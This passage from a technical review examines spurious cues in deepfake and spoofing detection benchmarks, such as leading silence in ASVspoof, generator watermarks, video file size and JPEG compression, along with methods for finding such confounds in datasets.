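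The cue is still useful for checking newer detectors. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026) describes a system of five small detectors, each trained to find a different trace of synthesis. The researchers added a sixth that used only the lengths of silences. This sixth detector gave very strong evidence of spoofing for one of the Tacotron 2 systems in the 2019 data, where the other five had been weak. The researchers treat this as a sign of a shortcut, not as an improvement.

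### Trimming the silence

The duration-only network shows that the cue was available, but not that larger detectors used it. Müller and colleagues therefore trained several larger detectors with and without the silence at the ends of the recordings. They also trained some on random 2.4-second slices, which often miss the opening silence. These are the EERs on the 2019 evaluation set:

| Detector | Untrimmed | Random slices | Trimmed |
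|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 5.87% | 24.68% | 27.23% |
| Convolutional and recurrent network | 7.48% | 20.02% | 26.27% |
| LSTM (a recurrent network) | 8.33% | 19.05% | 27.28% |
| RawNet2 | 3.61% | not tested | 15.50% |

(RawNet2, an official baseline for the 2021 challenge, always takes a four-second slice.)

In the first three rows, every detector without reliable access to the silence did worse than the tiny network that was given only the length of the silence. In a separate test, when the researchers trained an LSTM on untrimmed recordings and trimmed only the test recordings, its EER rose from 7.35% to 35.32%.

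These are large effects, but trimming removes the faint background noise and microphone traces in recorded silence as well as shortening it. Müller and colleagues point out that a synthesiser is unlikely to imitate these sounds perfectly. A detector that relied on them would be using legitimate evidence, and it would also get worse after trimming. In their results, they say that the detectors relied on either the duration of the silence or the silence itself. The trimming tests support that claim, but not the stronger suggestion in their conclusion that models may classify speech "primarily based on the duration of the silence".

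The length of the opening silence is unlikely to have been the main cue for the attack methods used in training. On the development set, it gives an EER of 31%, while the convolutional and recurrent network had an EER of only 0.15%. After trimming, the network's EER there was still only 0.68%, so it had learned other ways to recognise those methods. The evaluation set consists mostly of different methods, and without the silence, these other cues worked much less well on them. The silence was useful partly because it also helped the network detect unfamiliar text-to-speech systems.

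A network that has learned that genuine recordings open with silence will have trouble when none of them do, but the LSTM's rise to 35.32% may also have another cause. The network had not been trained on genuine recordings that start so abruptly, and that unfamiliarity could do harm even if silence had been equally common in both classes.

Müller and colleagues also gave their detectors the duration of the silence as an extra input, which did not improve performance. They presume that the detectors could already extract the duration from the audio. That may be right, but the extra input would also have made no difference if the sound of the silence was already a better cue to the label than its length.

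### Duration and content

Zhang and colleagues separated the two by training and testing networks on several edited versions of the 2019 data. They first used software to label each hundredth of a second as speech or silence, counting pauses between words as silence, and found that genuine recordings were about 40% silent on average.

The table shows the EERs of one of these, SENet, which works on spectrograms (pictures of how a sound's frequencies change over time). The top row uses the share of silence as the score, without a network. The table's text-to-speech attack, A10, used Tacotron 2, and A18 used voice conversion.

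| Available to the detector | Text-to-speech (A10) | Voice conversion (A18) | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of silence only | 0.39% | 46.3% | 18.2% |
| Silence, with the speech blanked out | 0.65% | 6.22% | 6.24% |
| Speech, with the silence blanked out | 0.81% | 5.15% | 3.44% |
| Speech, with the silence cut out | 35.0% | 2.38% | 20.1% |
| Whole recording | 0.37% | 1.24% | 1.14% |

Blanking out the silence removes only its sound, while cutting it out also removes its length and position. For A10, blanking raised the EER from 0.37% to 0.81%, and cutting raised it to 35.0%. Length and position therefore mattered far more than sound for detecting this attack, which supports the suspicion that duration was the main problem for text-to-speech.

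For the voice conversion attack A18, by contrast, the share of silence was almost useless as a cue, but a network given only the silence reached an EER of 6.22%, so the sound within the silence must have helped. Zhang and colleagues found that some converters leave out small noises, such as the lips touching. Removing the silence did little harm to detection in this case, because the speech contained enough evidence.

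The effect of cutting silence depends on how much of it the software removes. When Zhang and colleagues used longer time windows, which left more silence, SENet's EER fell from 20.1% to 8.7%. Two other networks improved by only about three percentage points.

Because the networks in the table learned from edited data, their scores show what information was available in each version. To find out what networks trained on the original data responded to, Zhang and colleagues added silence or noise to both ends of the spoofed evaluation recordings:

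| Added to spoofed recordings | SENet | LCNN | AASIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.14% | 6.76% | 1.59% |
| Silence from genuine recordings | 23.1% | 25.4% | 15.9% |
| Silence from spoofed recordings | 2.65% | 5.14% | 10.1% |
| White noise | 2.90% | 9.30% | 12.6% |

Silence from genuine recordings fooled all three networks. If SENet had relied on length alone, silence from spoofed recordings should have fooled it about as well, but this silence raised its EER by only 1.5 points. Most of it came from converted speech, so it probably carried signs of conversion that SENet detected. Of the three networks, AASIST had the lowest EER with silence from genuine recordings but the highest with silence from spoofed recordings and with white noise. The kind of sound therefore affected AASIST less, which is consistent with AASIST relying more on length. The comparison is imperfect because Zhang and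 colleagues chose the pieces of silence at random instead of matching their lengths.

Researchers disagree about whether the sound of the silent parts of a recording is a fair clue. Müller and colleagues accept it, provided that genuine and spoofed recordings have similar amounts of silence. The challenge organisers take the same view in *ASVspoof 2021* (2022), their analysis of that year's results. By contrast, *Phonetically Explainable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026) notes that some synthesisers output exact zeros where a real recording would have room noise, and treats this difference as a shortcut. For that study, the researchers trimmed the silence from their data as a precaution.

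The more permissive view of what counts as evidence seems right, since those zeros come from the synthesiser and not from data collection. But the precaution also makes sense, because an attacker can cover the zeros with recorded room noise or cut them out, so a detector that depends on them will be easy to fool.

### Silence as a mark of the dataset

The 2021 challenge included sets of recordings, unknown to the entrants, from which the organisers had removed the non-speech parts. The ten best logical access systems did substantially worse on these recordings, especially against text-to-speech. The best physical access systems also did worse, although replaying a recording does not change the length of its pauses. The physical access systems may have been using the sound of the pauses, but the cuts themselves could also have caused the worse results.

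The deepfake task showed how closely the amount of silence was tied to the source of a recording. Its evaluation set included speech from two voice conversion challenges, held in 2018 and 2020, that the training data did not cover. As in Zhang and colleagues' test, the organisers used the share of non-speech in each recording as the score:

| Recordings treated as genuine | Recordings treated as spoofed | EER |
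|---|---|---|
| Genuine, ASVspoof 2019 | Spoofed, all sources | 10.4% |
| Genuine, 2018 challenge | Spoofed, all sources | 44.2% |
| Genuine, 2020 challenge | Spoofed, all sources | 51.1% |
| Genuine, ASVspoof 2019 | Genuine, 2018 challenge | 11.9% |

The last row compares two sets of genuine recordings, with no spoofed speech. The share of non-speech distinguished them almost as well as it distinguished genuine from spoofed recordings in the first row. It mainly indicated that a recording came from the genuine set in ASVspoof 2019.

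The competing systems followed a similar pattern. The best one had an EER of 0.33% when all recordings came from ASVspoof 2019 and 15.63% on the full evaluation set. The organisers suspect that the systems had partly learned the amount of silence in the genuine training recordings. This is likely, but the sources also differ in speakers and recording conditions, so silence may not explain the whole gap.

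Elabid and Arar found that the silence cue fails on In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake recordings of public figures. They trained a simple classifier on the lengths of the silences in the 2019 data. Its EER was 18.8% or 23.4% on the 2019 evaluation set, depending on how quiet a sound had to be to count as silence. On In-the-Wild, its EER was between 49% and 58%. The genuine recordings there typically begin with no silence, while the fakes begin with about a quarter of a second of it.

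### Current detectors

Many current detectors use a large speech model pretrained on unlabelled recordings. Elabid and Arar tested one such model, WavLM Base, which has 12 main layers. They left the model unchanged and trained a small classifier on the output of each layer. They also avoided padding short recordings with zeros, which *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026) investigates as a possible cue.

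The researchers trimmed the silence at the ends in the training recordings, the test recordings, both or neither. These are the EERs for one version of the classifier, using the fourth layer:

| Training recordings | Test recordings | ASVspoof 2019 | In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrimmed | Untrimmed | 1.48% | 18.26% |
| Untrimmed | Trimmed | 7.75% | 17.63% |
| Trimmed | Untrimmed | 5.37% | 16.93% |
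| Trimmed | Trimmed | 5.99% | 15.08% |

The classifier trained on untrimmed recordings clearly depended on the silence, since its EER on the 2019 data rose about fivefold without it. Trimming only the test recordings raised the EER for every layer, by 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points. Even so, the EER of 5.99% with trimming throughout is much lower than the 15% to 27% that Müller and colleagues reported with the same trimming threshold. The newer speech model seems to extract much better evidence from the speech itself.

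Trimming slightly improved this classifier's result on In-the-Wild, from 18.26% to 15.08%. The difference could be due to the particular speakers in the test, but similar improvements were clearer for several other layers. A shortcut can therefore improve a benchmark score while making a detector no better, or even worse, on other data.

In *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?*, Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues (2026) examined three detectors built on a similar speech model, using ASVspoof 5, a newer edition of the benchmark. They used Integrated Gradients, an attribution method, to find the moments that most affected each detector's score. Three researchers then listened to 100 recordings and described what they heard at those moments. AASIST often responded to unusually clean silence, CA-MHFA to particular speech sounds, and SLS to the edges of words and missing frequencies.

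They checked these descriptions by editing the speech model's output. For moments without speech, they replaced 90% of the output with an average taken from silence in genuine recordings. This changed the sound of the silence that the detector received, but not its length. They then measured the false acceptance rate (the share of fakes that pass as genuine) without changing any detector's threshold.

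| Detector | EER before | EER after | False acceptance before | False acceptance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 4.06% | 5.08% | 4.06% | 99.99% |
| CA-MHFA | 5.26% | 5.32% | 5.26% | 5.50% |
| SLS | 3.98% | 4.54% | 3.98% | 47.01% |

Staněk and colleagues call the effect on AASIST catastrophic, and in practice it would be, because a detector with that threshold would accept almost every fake. The edit pushed nearly all the scores towards "genuine", but the EER rose by only about one percentage point, so AASIST still ranked most genuine recordings above most fakes. The sound of the silence therefore strongly affects AASIST's scores, but AASIST can tell the classes apart almost as well without it. It may still have used the length of the silence, and the speech model could have carried some information about the silence into neighbouring moments.

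AASIST's EER rose much more, to 17.81%, when the researchers smoothed over the loudest speech sounds. They suggest the model treated the smoothing itself as a sign of a fake, so this result does not prove that the model normally relies on those sounds.

### The copyright tag and the silence

Like the copyright tag, the silence appeared in both the training and test sets. But it affected a far larger share of its benchmark and is harder to remove cleanly because it can contain legitimate evidence.

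| | Copyright tag in Pascal VOC 2007 | Silence in ASVspoof 2019 logical access |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | One horse-themed website marked its photographs | Recordings kept the silence at their ends, while most text-to-speech systems produced little |
| Share of the class affected | About 20% of horse photographs | Most genuine recordings, which have more silence than fakes from all ten text-to-speech methods in the evaluation set |
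| Presence in the test set | About as common as in training | Present, and more informative than in the development set |
| Legitimate content | None | Background noise, breathing and other sounds that synthesis may imitate badly |
| Effect of removal | The Fisher vector classifier no longer found the horse in one edited photograph; the effect on AP is unknown | ResNet's EER rose from 5.87% to 27.23%, partly because trimming may also remove legitimate evidence |

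## Do watermarks, video and image forgery benchmarks raise the same problem?

They do. Researchers have found that a watermark, a few hundredths of a second of silence, the size of a video file or the type of image compression can separate real examples from fake ones. In most of these cases, the real and fake examples were processed differently before they entered the dataset, and the cue results from that difference. The evidence is weaker for face anti-spoofing, where detectors do much worse on new datasets but it is harder to link the failure to a particular cue.

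### A watermark on every fake

Some speech generators add an inaudible watermark to their output so that software can later identify it as synthetic. Chatterbox, an open-source generator from Resemble AI, does this by default with a watermark called PerTh. This is the closest counterpart of the horse tag, because anyone who collects Chatterbox speech to train a detector also collects the watermark, while the real speech has none.

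Müller and Debus (2026), in *The Watermark Shortcut*, trained two versions of the AASIST detector on the ASVspoof 2019 logical access data. One version learned from the original recordings. For the other, they added PerTh to every fake training recording and left the real ones alone. They also trimmed the silence at the ends of all recordings, so that its length could not give away the labels. These are the EERs, averaged over three training runs:

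| Test recordings | Watermark on | Trained without watermarks | Trained with watermarked fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | Fakes only | 10.7% | 0.7% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | Neither | 13.8% | 31.2% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | Real speech only | 16.4% | 74.6% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | Both | 12.9% | 17.4% |
| ASVspoof 2021 | Neither | 14.3% | 23.0% |
| In-the-Wild | Neither | 18.7% | 27.4% |

The second detector would look almost perfect on an ordinary benchmark with the watermark on the fakes in both training and testing. Without the watermark, its EER rises to 31.2%. With the watermark on real speech instead, the EER reaches 74.6%, which is worse than guessing, because the detector scores most watermarked real recordings as more likely to be fake than the fakes themselves.

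The paper's abstract describes this last failure as a rise in EER from 16% to 75%, but those figures are the two detectors' EERs on the same watermarked real speech. The second detector's EER rises from 31.2% to 74.6% when real speech carries the watermark.

The EER also understates the damage, because it allows for a shift in all the scores by choosing a new threshold, while a detector in use keeps its old one. When both classes carried the watermark, the second detector's EER was only 17.4%, but at its normal threshold it called 58% of the real recordings fake. The first detector mislabelled only 0.3% of watermarked real recordings. At the normal threshold, the second detector also missed 80% of fakes without a watermark, compared with 37% for the first.

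The first detector, which was not trained on watermarked audio, had its lowest EER when only the fakes had the watermark and its highest when only the real speech did. The watermark may therefore make speech score as slightly more synthetic even without such training. This effect is small compared with that of training on watermarked fakes, but it makes Müller and Debus's account slightly too strong, since they write that the first detector barely reacts to the watermark and attribute every effect to the training.

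The recordings in the last two rows of the table carried no added watermark, but the second detector's EER was still about nine points higher than the first's. The second detector seems to have learned less about the traces of synthesis, as the theory of gradient starvation would predict. Unlike the horse tag, the watermark was on every training example of its class.

Two other detectors, Nes2Net and TCM-ADD, failed in the same way. When trained on watermarked fakes, they had EERs of 0.3% and 0.5% on watermarked fakes, 20.2% and 21.9% without the watermark, and 80.3% and 67.0% with the watermark on real speech. Versions trained without watermarks had EERs between 5.4% and 10.8% in all three conditions.

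### A commercial detector

Müller and Debus also tested a commercial detector through its public interface. They added different watermarks to real English speech, using 100 recordings for each, and noted the detector's "fakeness" score and its verdict:

| Watermark on real speech | Real recordings called fake | Average fakeness score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 7.8% |
| WavMark | 0% | 4.3% |
| AudioSeal | 7% | 13.0% |
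| SilentCipher | 10% | 13.1% |
| PerTh | 13% | 19.3% |
| All four | 8% | 15.9% |

The vendor confirmed that its training data included a lot of speech from generators that add PerTh by default, so a learned shortcut probably explains PerTh's effect. The results for the other watermarks are less certain. For AudioSeal, the difference from unmarked speech is only three recordings in 100. All four watermarks together had less effect than PerTh alone, perhaps because WavMark lowered the score.

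Unlike the laboratory detector, the commercial one caught nearly all the fakes, with or without a watermark. Müller and Debus attribute this to its larger training set, from which it had also learned real traces of synthesis. The arithmetic of the horse tag suggests another reason. If half the fakes in a training set carry a watermark and none of the real recordings do, a watermark is conclusive evidence of a fake, but its absence only halves the odds of one. In the laboratory experiment, every training fake had the watermark, so its absence was strong evidence of real speech. A vendor that gathers fakes from many generators will have plenty without a watermark. Its detector can then label watermarked real speech as fake and still catch unmarked fakes.

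To remove the shortcut, Müller and Debus retrained AASIST on the original recordings plus a copy of the whole set with PerTh added to every recording, real and fake, so the watermark carried no information about the label. On recordings without watermarks, the EERs were 14.4% for ASVspoof 2019, 14.6% for ASVspoof 2021 and 17.4% for In-the-Wild, all close to those of the detector trained without watermarks. Adding PerTh to real speech changed the share that the retrained detector classified as fake by less than one percentage point. The repair is convincing only for a known watermark, because training and testing used the same one.

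### Watermarks as domain shift

An earlier study, *The Impact of Audio Watermarking on Audio Anti-Spoofing Countermeasures* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), treated watermarks as a domain shift. The team, which is not the one that edited the silences in ASVspoof, added watermarks to real and fake recordings in the same proportions. The watermark therefore could not reveal the label, and any harm had to come from how it changed the sound.

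A first set of nine watermarking methods did modest harm. One detector's EER on In-the-Wild rose from 7.32% to 8.46% when three-quarters of the recordings had a watermark. With a second set of methods, it rose to 13.41%. Zhang and colleagues call the first set "seen" and the second "unseen", but this detector had trained without any watermarks, so both sets were new to it and the second must disturb the speech more.

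Those labels do apply to the versions retrained with the first set of watermarks. One version, trained directly on a half-watermarked dataset, had an EER of 15.66% on the second set. Another, trained with a method designed to preserve what the detector had already learned, had 14.78%. Both did worse than the detector that had never trained on a watermark. Training on one set of watermarks therefore did not protect against the other, which is a reason to doubt that the repair for PerTh would work on a new watermark.

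The two studies are compatible. A watermark spread evenly over both classes makes detection somewhat harder, but one found only on the training fakes can teach a detector a rule that reverses its ranking of real and fake samples.

### A moment of silence in deepfake videos

Silence also revealed which videos were fake in two deepfake collections, FakeAVCeleb and AV-Deepfake1M, in which the picture, the sound or both may be fake. Smeu, Boldisor and colleagues (2024), in *Circumventing shortcuts in audio-visual deepfake detection datasets with unsupervised learning*, found that the fakes start with 25 to 30 milliseconds of silence, less than the length of one frame at 25 frames a second. A score based on this silence alone reached an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of about 98% on both collections, where guessing gives 50%. In ASVspoof 2019, by contrast, silence at the start was a sign of real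 speech.

Smeu and colleagues suspect that the generated audio is slightly shorter than the video, but they have not confirmed this. *DeepFake Doctor* (2025) adds some support by showing that the silence appears in every type of manipulation with fake audio in FakeAVCeleb. All of the dataset's fake audio comes from a single voice-cloning system, SV2TTS, so one quirk in how the dataset's makers produced or attached the sound could have added the silence to thousands of videos.

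Detectors trained on these collections did worse after Smeu and colleagues trimmed the silence, so the detectors had been using it. As an alternative, the researchers trained a model only on real videos to learn how sound and picture normally fit together. A model trained without fakes cannot learn to associate silence with the label "fake". It might still treat an abrupt silence at the start as unusual, but nothing in its training would make it give that more weight than a mismatch between voice and lips.

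### The size of a video file

In the same two data sources, file size is a cue that can be used without examining the picture or sound. In *File Size as a Potential Dataset Bias in Audio-Visual Deepfake Data*, Astrid and Foteinopoulou (2026) examined FakeAVCeleb, the 1M-Deepfakes Detection Challenge data (which come from AV-Deepfake1M) and DFDC, an older collection of mostly face swaps. They ranked the videos by file size, counting larger files as more likely fake, and then by file size divided by duration. A 10-second, 5-megabyte video scores 0.5 on the second measure.

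| Score | 1M-Deepfakes | FakeAVCeleb | DFDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| File size | 70.1% AUC | 66.3% AUC | 50.0% AUC |
| File size per second | 91.2% AUC | 85.8% AUC | Not given |

In the first two collections, fakes tend to be larger than real videos of the same length. In DFDC, file size alone is no better than guessing, and a plot of size against duration shows no clear separation either. Large files are therefore a feature of how some collections came about, not of deepfakes in general. (The FakeAVCeleb figures rest on only 70 real and 70 fake videos.)

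The makers of both affected collections created the fakes from existing real videos. Astrid and Foteinopoulou suggest, as one possible cause among several, that extra processing or different compression settings may have made the fake files larger. They leave open whether this matters to ordinary detectors, which receive the decoded picture and sound but not the file's size. Nobody has yet shown that file size is a shortcut as well as an artefact. It would become one if the settings that enlarge the file also left traces in the picture or sound.

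Their most useful result may be that the cue transfers between the two datasets. A simple logistic regression on size and duration reached an AUC of 84.9% when trained on 1M-Deepfakes and tested on FakeAVCeleb, and 86.5% in the reverse direction. Developers often test a detector on a second dataset to see whether it has learned something general. That test can't expose a cue that both datasets share, so a detector that had learned only this cue would appear to generalise well.

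### Fake or JPEG?

Image compression leaves traces that detectors use. JPEG files save space by discarding fine detail, and a quality setting of up to 100 controls how much they keep. PNG files keep every pixel exactly. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) examined six collections of real and generated images and found that the real photographs had usually been compressed as JPEGs, while the generated images were PNG files.

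The GenImage collection takes its real photographs from ImageNet, mostly at JPEG quality 96, and its fakes from eight image generators. Researchers trained standard image networks to separate the two. When they compressed the fakes in the test set, the networks labelled many more of them as real, even at quality 95.

This result has two possible explanations. The networks may have treated JPEG compression as a sign of a real photograph, or the compression may have destroyed the traces left by the generator. To separate these, Grommelt and colleagues took real photographs of faces that had never been compressed, which contain no generator's traces to destroy. They then compressed them more and more heavily. These are the results for the network trained on fakes from the generator Midjourney:

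| Version of the real photographs | Correctly labelled real |
|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 80.5% |
| JPEG quality 95 | 94.8% |
| JPEG quality 90 | 98.9% |
| JPEG quality 60 | 100% |

Damaging a photograph made the network more certain that it was real. This is much stronger evidence of a shortcut than the first test.

Image size was a second cue. Each generator produces squares of a fixed size, from 128 to 1,024 pixels across, while most of the real photographs measure around 450 pixels and vary in shape. The network resizes every image to 224 pixels, which leaves traces that depend on the amount of resizing. A network trained on fakes from BigGAN, which are 128 pixels across, recognised most real photographs but did poorly on the very small ones.

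Grommelt and colleagues then retrained the networks on images matched for compression. On test images at JPEG quality 95, average accuracy rose from 53.9%, barely better than guessing, to 67.2%. When they also matched the training images for size, average accuracy across all eight generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for one type of network and from 74.1% to 85.8% for another, even though the training set had shrunk from about 320,000 images to 75,000.

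The 11-point gain cannot all be credited to removing the two cues. Matching compression alone improved accuracy across generators only slightly, and the step that matched size also changed how the researchers cropped the images and balanced the subjects shown in real and fake ones. Clearer evidence comes from networks trained on Stable Diffusion images. They had done very well on images from Wukong, another generator with the same output size, but matching the sizes cut their accuracy there by about seven points. Part of their apparent ability to recognise images from a new generator therefore came from recognising a familiar image size.

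### What became of the JPEG cue

Researchers now often correct for this problem. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) compresses all of GenImage's fakes at JPEG quality 96 before testing and describes this as established practice. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) does much the same, and also tests on fakes generated from descriptions of the real images, so that a picture's subject doesn't reveal whether it is fake. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) saves every image, real or fake, with the same software and compression settings.

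Compressing every image the same way as a last step may not erase the traces of earlier compression. Grommelt and colleagues point out that compressing an image twice is not the same as compressing it once. A photograph that was already a JPEG will have been compressed twice after this step, while a newly generated image will have been compressed only once. For the same reason, they argue that compressing training images at random, a common way to make detectors more robust, weakens the cue without removing it.

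The cue also persists in other data. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) examined a set of real faces and faces generated by StyleGAN, all stored as JPEG files. The real images all used one table of compression settings and the fakes another, so the file header was enough to separate them without reading any pixels. Several detectors did well on this set but collapsed on a second one made of screenshots, all rescaled and recompressed in the same way. The paper acknowledges that the detectors may have lost a compression cue or may have failed because the images were unfamiliar. The comparison can't separate these explanations because the screenshots changed both the compression and the kind of image.

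An artefact can distort even the score of a detector that has learned nothing from the benchmark. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) tested methods that need no training on labelled fakes. On the original GenImage files, heavy JPEG compression seemed to improve one of them, raising its AUC by 0.022, an implausible result for a method that looks for faint traces. Saving all the images at the same quality first reduced the gain to 0.011, nearly all of it from BigGAN's small images. The fault lay with the benchmark, since the detector had no training in which to learn a shortcut.

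Newer detectors still respond to compression. *BIAS-ID* (2026) measured how their scores change when an image is altered in ways that should not matter. For AIDE and SPAI, heavier JPEG compression went with lower scores, towards "real", as one would expect from the old difference between JPEG photographs and PNG fakes. The scores of a third detector, DRCT, moved the other way with WebP, a newer image format. The paper suggests that the detectors may not have been trained on WebP images, which would make the WebP effect a domain shift.

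### Faces in front of a camera

Face anti-spoofing systems try to detect when an attacker holds up a printed photograph or a screen to a camera that expects a live person. *LoRA-based Adaptation Alone Is Not Enough* (Lorenz, George and Marcel, 2026) adapted 32 pretrained image models to this task by training a small number of extra weights. Each model was trained on one of four public datasets at a time and tested on all four. The paper reports the average of the share of attacks accepted and the share of live faces rejected, at a threshold chosen on the training dataset's development images. Guessing gives 50%.

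| Model | Error on the same dataset | Error on the other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.3% | 21.8% |
| Image model from LLaVA-NeXT | 0.4% | 19.8% |
| InternViT-6B | 0.7% | 39.8% |
| Range for all 32 models | 0.3–5.2% | 19.8–42.6% |

An error below 1% on one dataset was almost useless for predicting error on the others. The CLIP model's average error on the other datasets was about 10% after training on the Replay-Attack dataset, but about 33% after training on MSU-MFSD. When Lorenz and colleagues plotted the internal features of the three best models, the images clustered by the dataset they came from, not by whether they showed a live face or an attack. The models were thus very sensitive to cameras, lighting and other recording conditions.

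That sensitivity may reflect only domain shift, not a shortcut, if a dataset's live faces and attacks were recorded with the same cameras. The fixed threshold may also account for some of the error, as it did for AASIST on audio with edited silence. In *Towards Generalized Face Anti-Spoofing from a Frequency Shortcut View*, Cao and Ma (2025) propose a more specific cause. They argue that face-spoofing detectors rely on whichever bands of coarse or fine detail are easiest to learn, and they design a network that retains more of the other bands.

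Some face datasets contain cues that differ between the classes. *CelebA-Spoof* (2020) took its live faces from CelebA, an existing collection of celebrity photographs. Its spoofed images are new pictures, taken with the project's own devices, of attack props made from some of those photographs. The cameras, lighting and later processing can therefore all differ between live and spoofed images. A detector could use these differences as a shortcut, but how the dataset was made does not show that any detector does.

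### Two routes into a dataset

The makers of a forgery benchmark usually collect real examples as they are, but they have to produce the fakes, which adds steps such as generating, resizing, combining audio with video and saving the file again. Because real and fake examples go through different steps, any step that leaves a trace can reveal the label.

In the horse case the photographer was a confounder, but in a forgery benchmark being fake leads to a certain kind of processing, which leaves the trace. Real evidence of forgery arises in the same way, so a causal diagram drawn from the dataset alone would not distinguish the use of a PNG file from the marks of a synthesiser. The difference depends on which steps a forger cannot avoid. A cloned voice has to come out of a synthesiser, and a face on a screen has to pass through a second camera, but a forger does not have to save an image as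 a PNG file or start a soundtrack with 25 milliseconds of silence.

The watermark is an awkward case by this standard because the generator adds it, so fakes also carry it outside the benchmark. Müller and Debus accept that it can be informative where nobody is trying to deceive. But a forger can choose a generator that adds no watermark, and someone can add one to a real recording to discredit it. Müller and Debus therefore want the detector to ignore the watermark and a separate tool to check for it. Grommelt and colleagues had already raised a similar worry about image generators that fingerprint their output, because a detector that learns one generator's fingerprint learns nothing about other generators.

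## Can a confound be found in the data before a model is trusted?

Several quick tests can find a misleading cue in a dataset before anyone relies on a model trained on it. A developer can compare simple properties between the classes, train a model on a part of the input that should not be enough to identify the class, train a model to predict where each example came from, or check who supplied the examples. These tests can show that a cue is available but not that a particular model uses it, and each test can detect only some kinds of cue. Counting the photographs by owner and class would probably have revealed the horse tag.

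### Comparing the classes

Artefacts are hard to find by looking through examples one at a time. Annotators labelled the photographs in Pascal VOC 2007 and an organiser then checked every annotation (Everingham and colleagues), yet they missed the copyright tags. A tag on a single photograph looks unremarkable. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) point out that artefacts become visible only across a whole dataset, where models find them.

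A developer can also look for a confound in the data by measuring a simple property of every example, such as its duration, loudness, file size or border colour, and comparing the classes. Comparing only the averages can miss a confound. Suppose every genuine recording opens with half a second of silence, while half the fakes open with none and the other half with a full second. Both classes average half a second, but the length of the silence separates them perfectly.

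The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids this problem by comparing whole distributions. Let *P*(*x*) be the share of genuine recordings in category *x*, *Q*(*x*) the share of spoofed ones, and *M*(*x*) the average of the two. Then

JSD = ½ Σ *P*(*x*) log₂[*P*(*x*)/*M*(*x*)] + ½ Σ *Q*(*x*) log₂[*Q*(*x*)/*M*(*x*)].

The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. Here is the calculation for an invented dataset in which 90% of genuine recordings and 20% of spoofed ones open with a long silence:

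| Opening silence | *P* (genuine) | *Q* (spoofed) | *M* | *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) | *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.45 | −0.217 | 0.664 |
| Long | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.639 | −0.292 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.422 | 0.372 |

If the two classes are equally common, the silence provides about 0.40 bits of information about the label (half of 0.422 plus half of 0.372), out of the 1 bit needed to know it for certain. Someone who called every recording with a long silence genuine would be right 85% of the time.

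The divergence for the horse tag is much lower, only about 0.10 if the tag appears on 20% of horse photographs and, as assumed earlier, 0.1% of the others. The tag is close to conclusive where it appears, but the divergence averages over all the photographs, and most horse photographs have no tag. A developer who investigated only large divergences might therefore dismiss the tag. It also helps to look at the ratio between the classes in each category. The tag is 200 times as common on horse photographs as on others, while a short silence in the invented dataset is only eight times as common in fakes.

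The divergence also depends on the categories the developer chooses, and small samples give a positive value even if the classes do not really differ. Shuffling the labels and recalculating the divergence shows how large a value chance alone could produce.

Each generator's fakes need a separate comparison with genuine speech. Müller and colleagues plotted the average length of silence for each attack method in ASVspoof 2019. Zhang and colleagues found that the share of silence differed significantly between genuine speech and the output of every text-to-speech method except A02. Pooling all the fakes would hide such an exception, and could also hide an artefact in a single generator's output.

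Not every difference between genuine and spoofed speech is an artefact. *Evaluating Generalization and Robustness in Russian Anti-Spoofing* (2026) compares their naturalness and intelligibility in a new benchmark and finds different patterns of quality. Some of the fakes are clearly degraded, which may be legitimate evidence of synthesis.

### Hiding part of the input

Comparing properties can reveal a confound only if someone has thought to measure it. A partial-input test leaves more of the search to a model. The developer removes a part of each example that the task should require, trains a new model on the rest, and tests it on examples reduced in the same way. If the model beats chance, the remaining data contain a cue. Müller and colleagues ran an extreme version of this test when they trained a network on only the length of the opening silence.

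The best-known early result comes from natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true (entailment), possibly true (neutral) or definitely false (contradiction). Crowd workers built SNLI, a large collection of such pairs, by writing one hypothesis per label for each premise. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. The task should be impossible without the premise, but the classifier got 67.0% of the test examples right, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, which has more varied kinds of text, it scored 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, against about 35%.

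The workers apparently used quick tricks. They often wrote contradictions with words such as "nobody" and "never", entailments with vaguer words such as "animal", and neutral hypotheses by adding a reason or purpose. Length was also a cue, since the median neutral hypothesis had nine words, while 60% of entailments had seven or fewer. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, because their sample entailment contained both "animals" and "outdoors".

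Gururangan and colleagues then split the test examples into easy ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three models that read both sentences scored 93.4% on the easy examples of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard ones. They conclude that such models rely heavily on the artefacts. But a model that copied the hypothesis-only classifier would have got every hard example wrong, so the best model must have used other information as well.

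Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested more directly whether models ignore the premise. They chose examples that a simple model or a hypothesis-only model had got right, then rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. In one example, the hypothesis was that a girl is riding her ox in a desert, and moving her from a green field to the Sahara in the premise changed the label from contradiction to entailment. A model that used only the hypothesis would give the same answer as before and be wrong.

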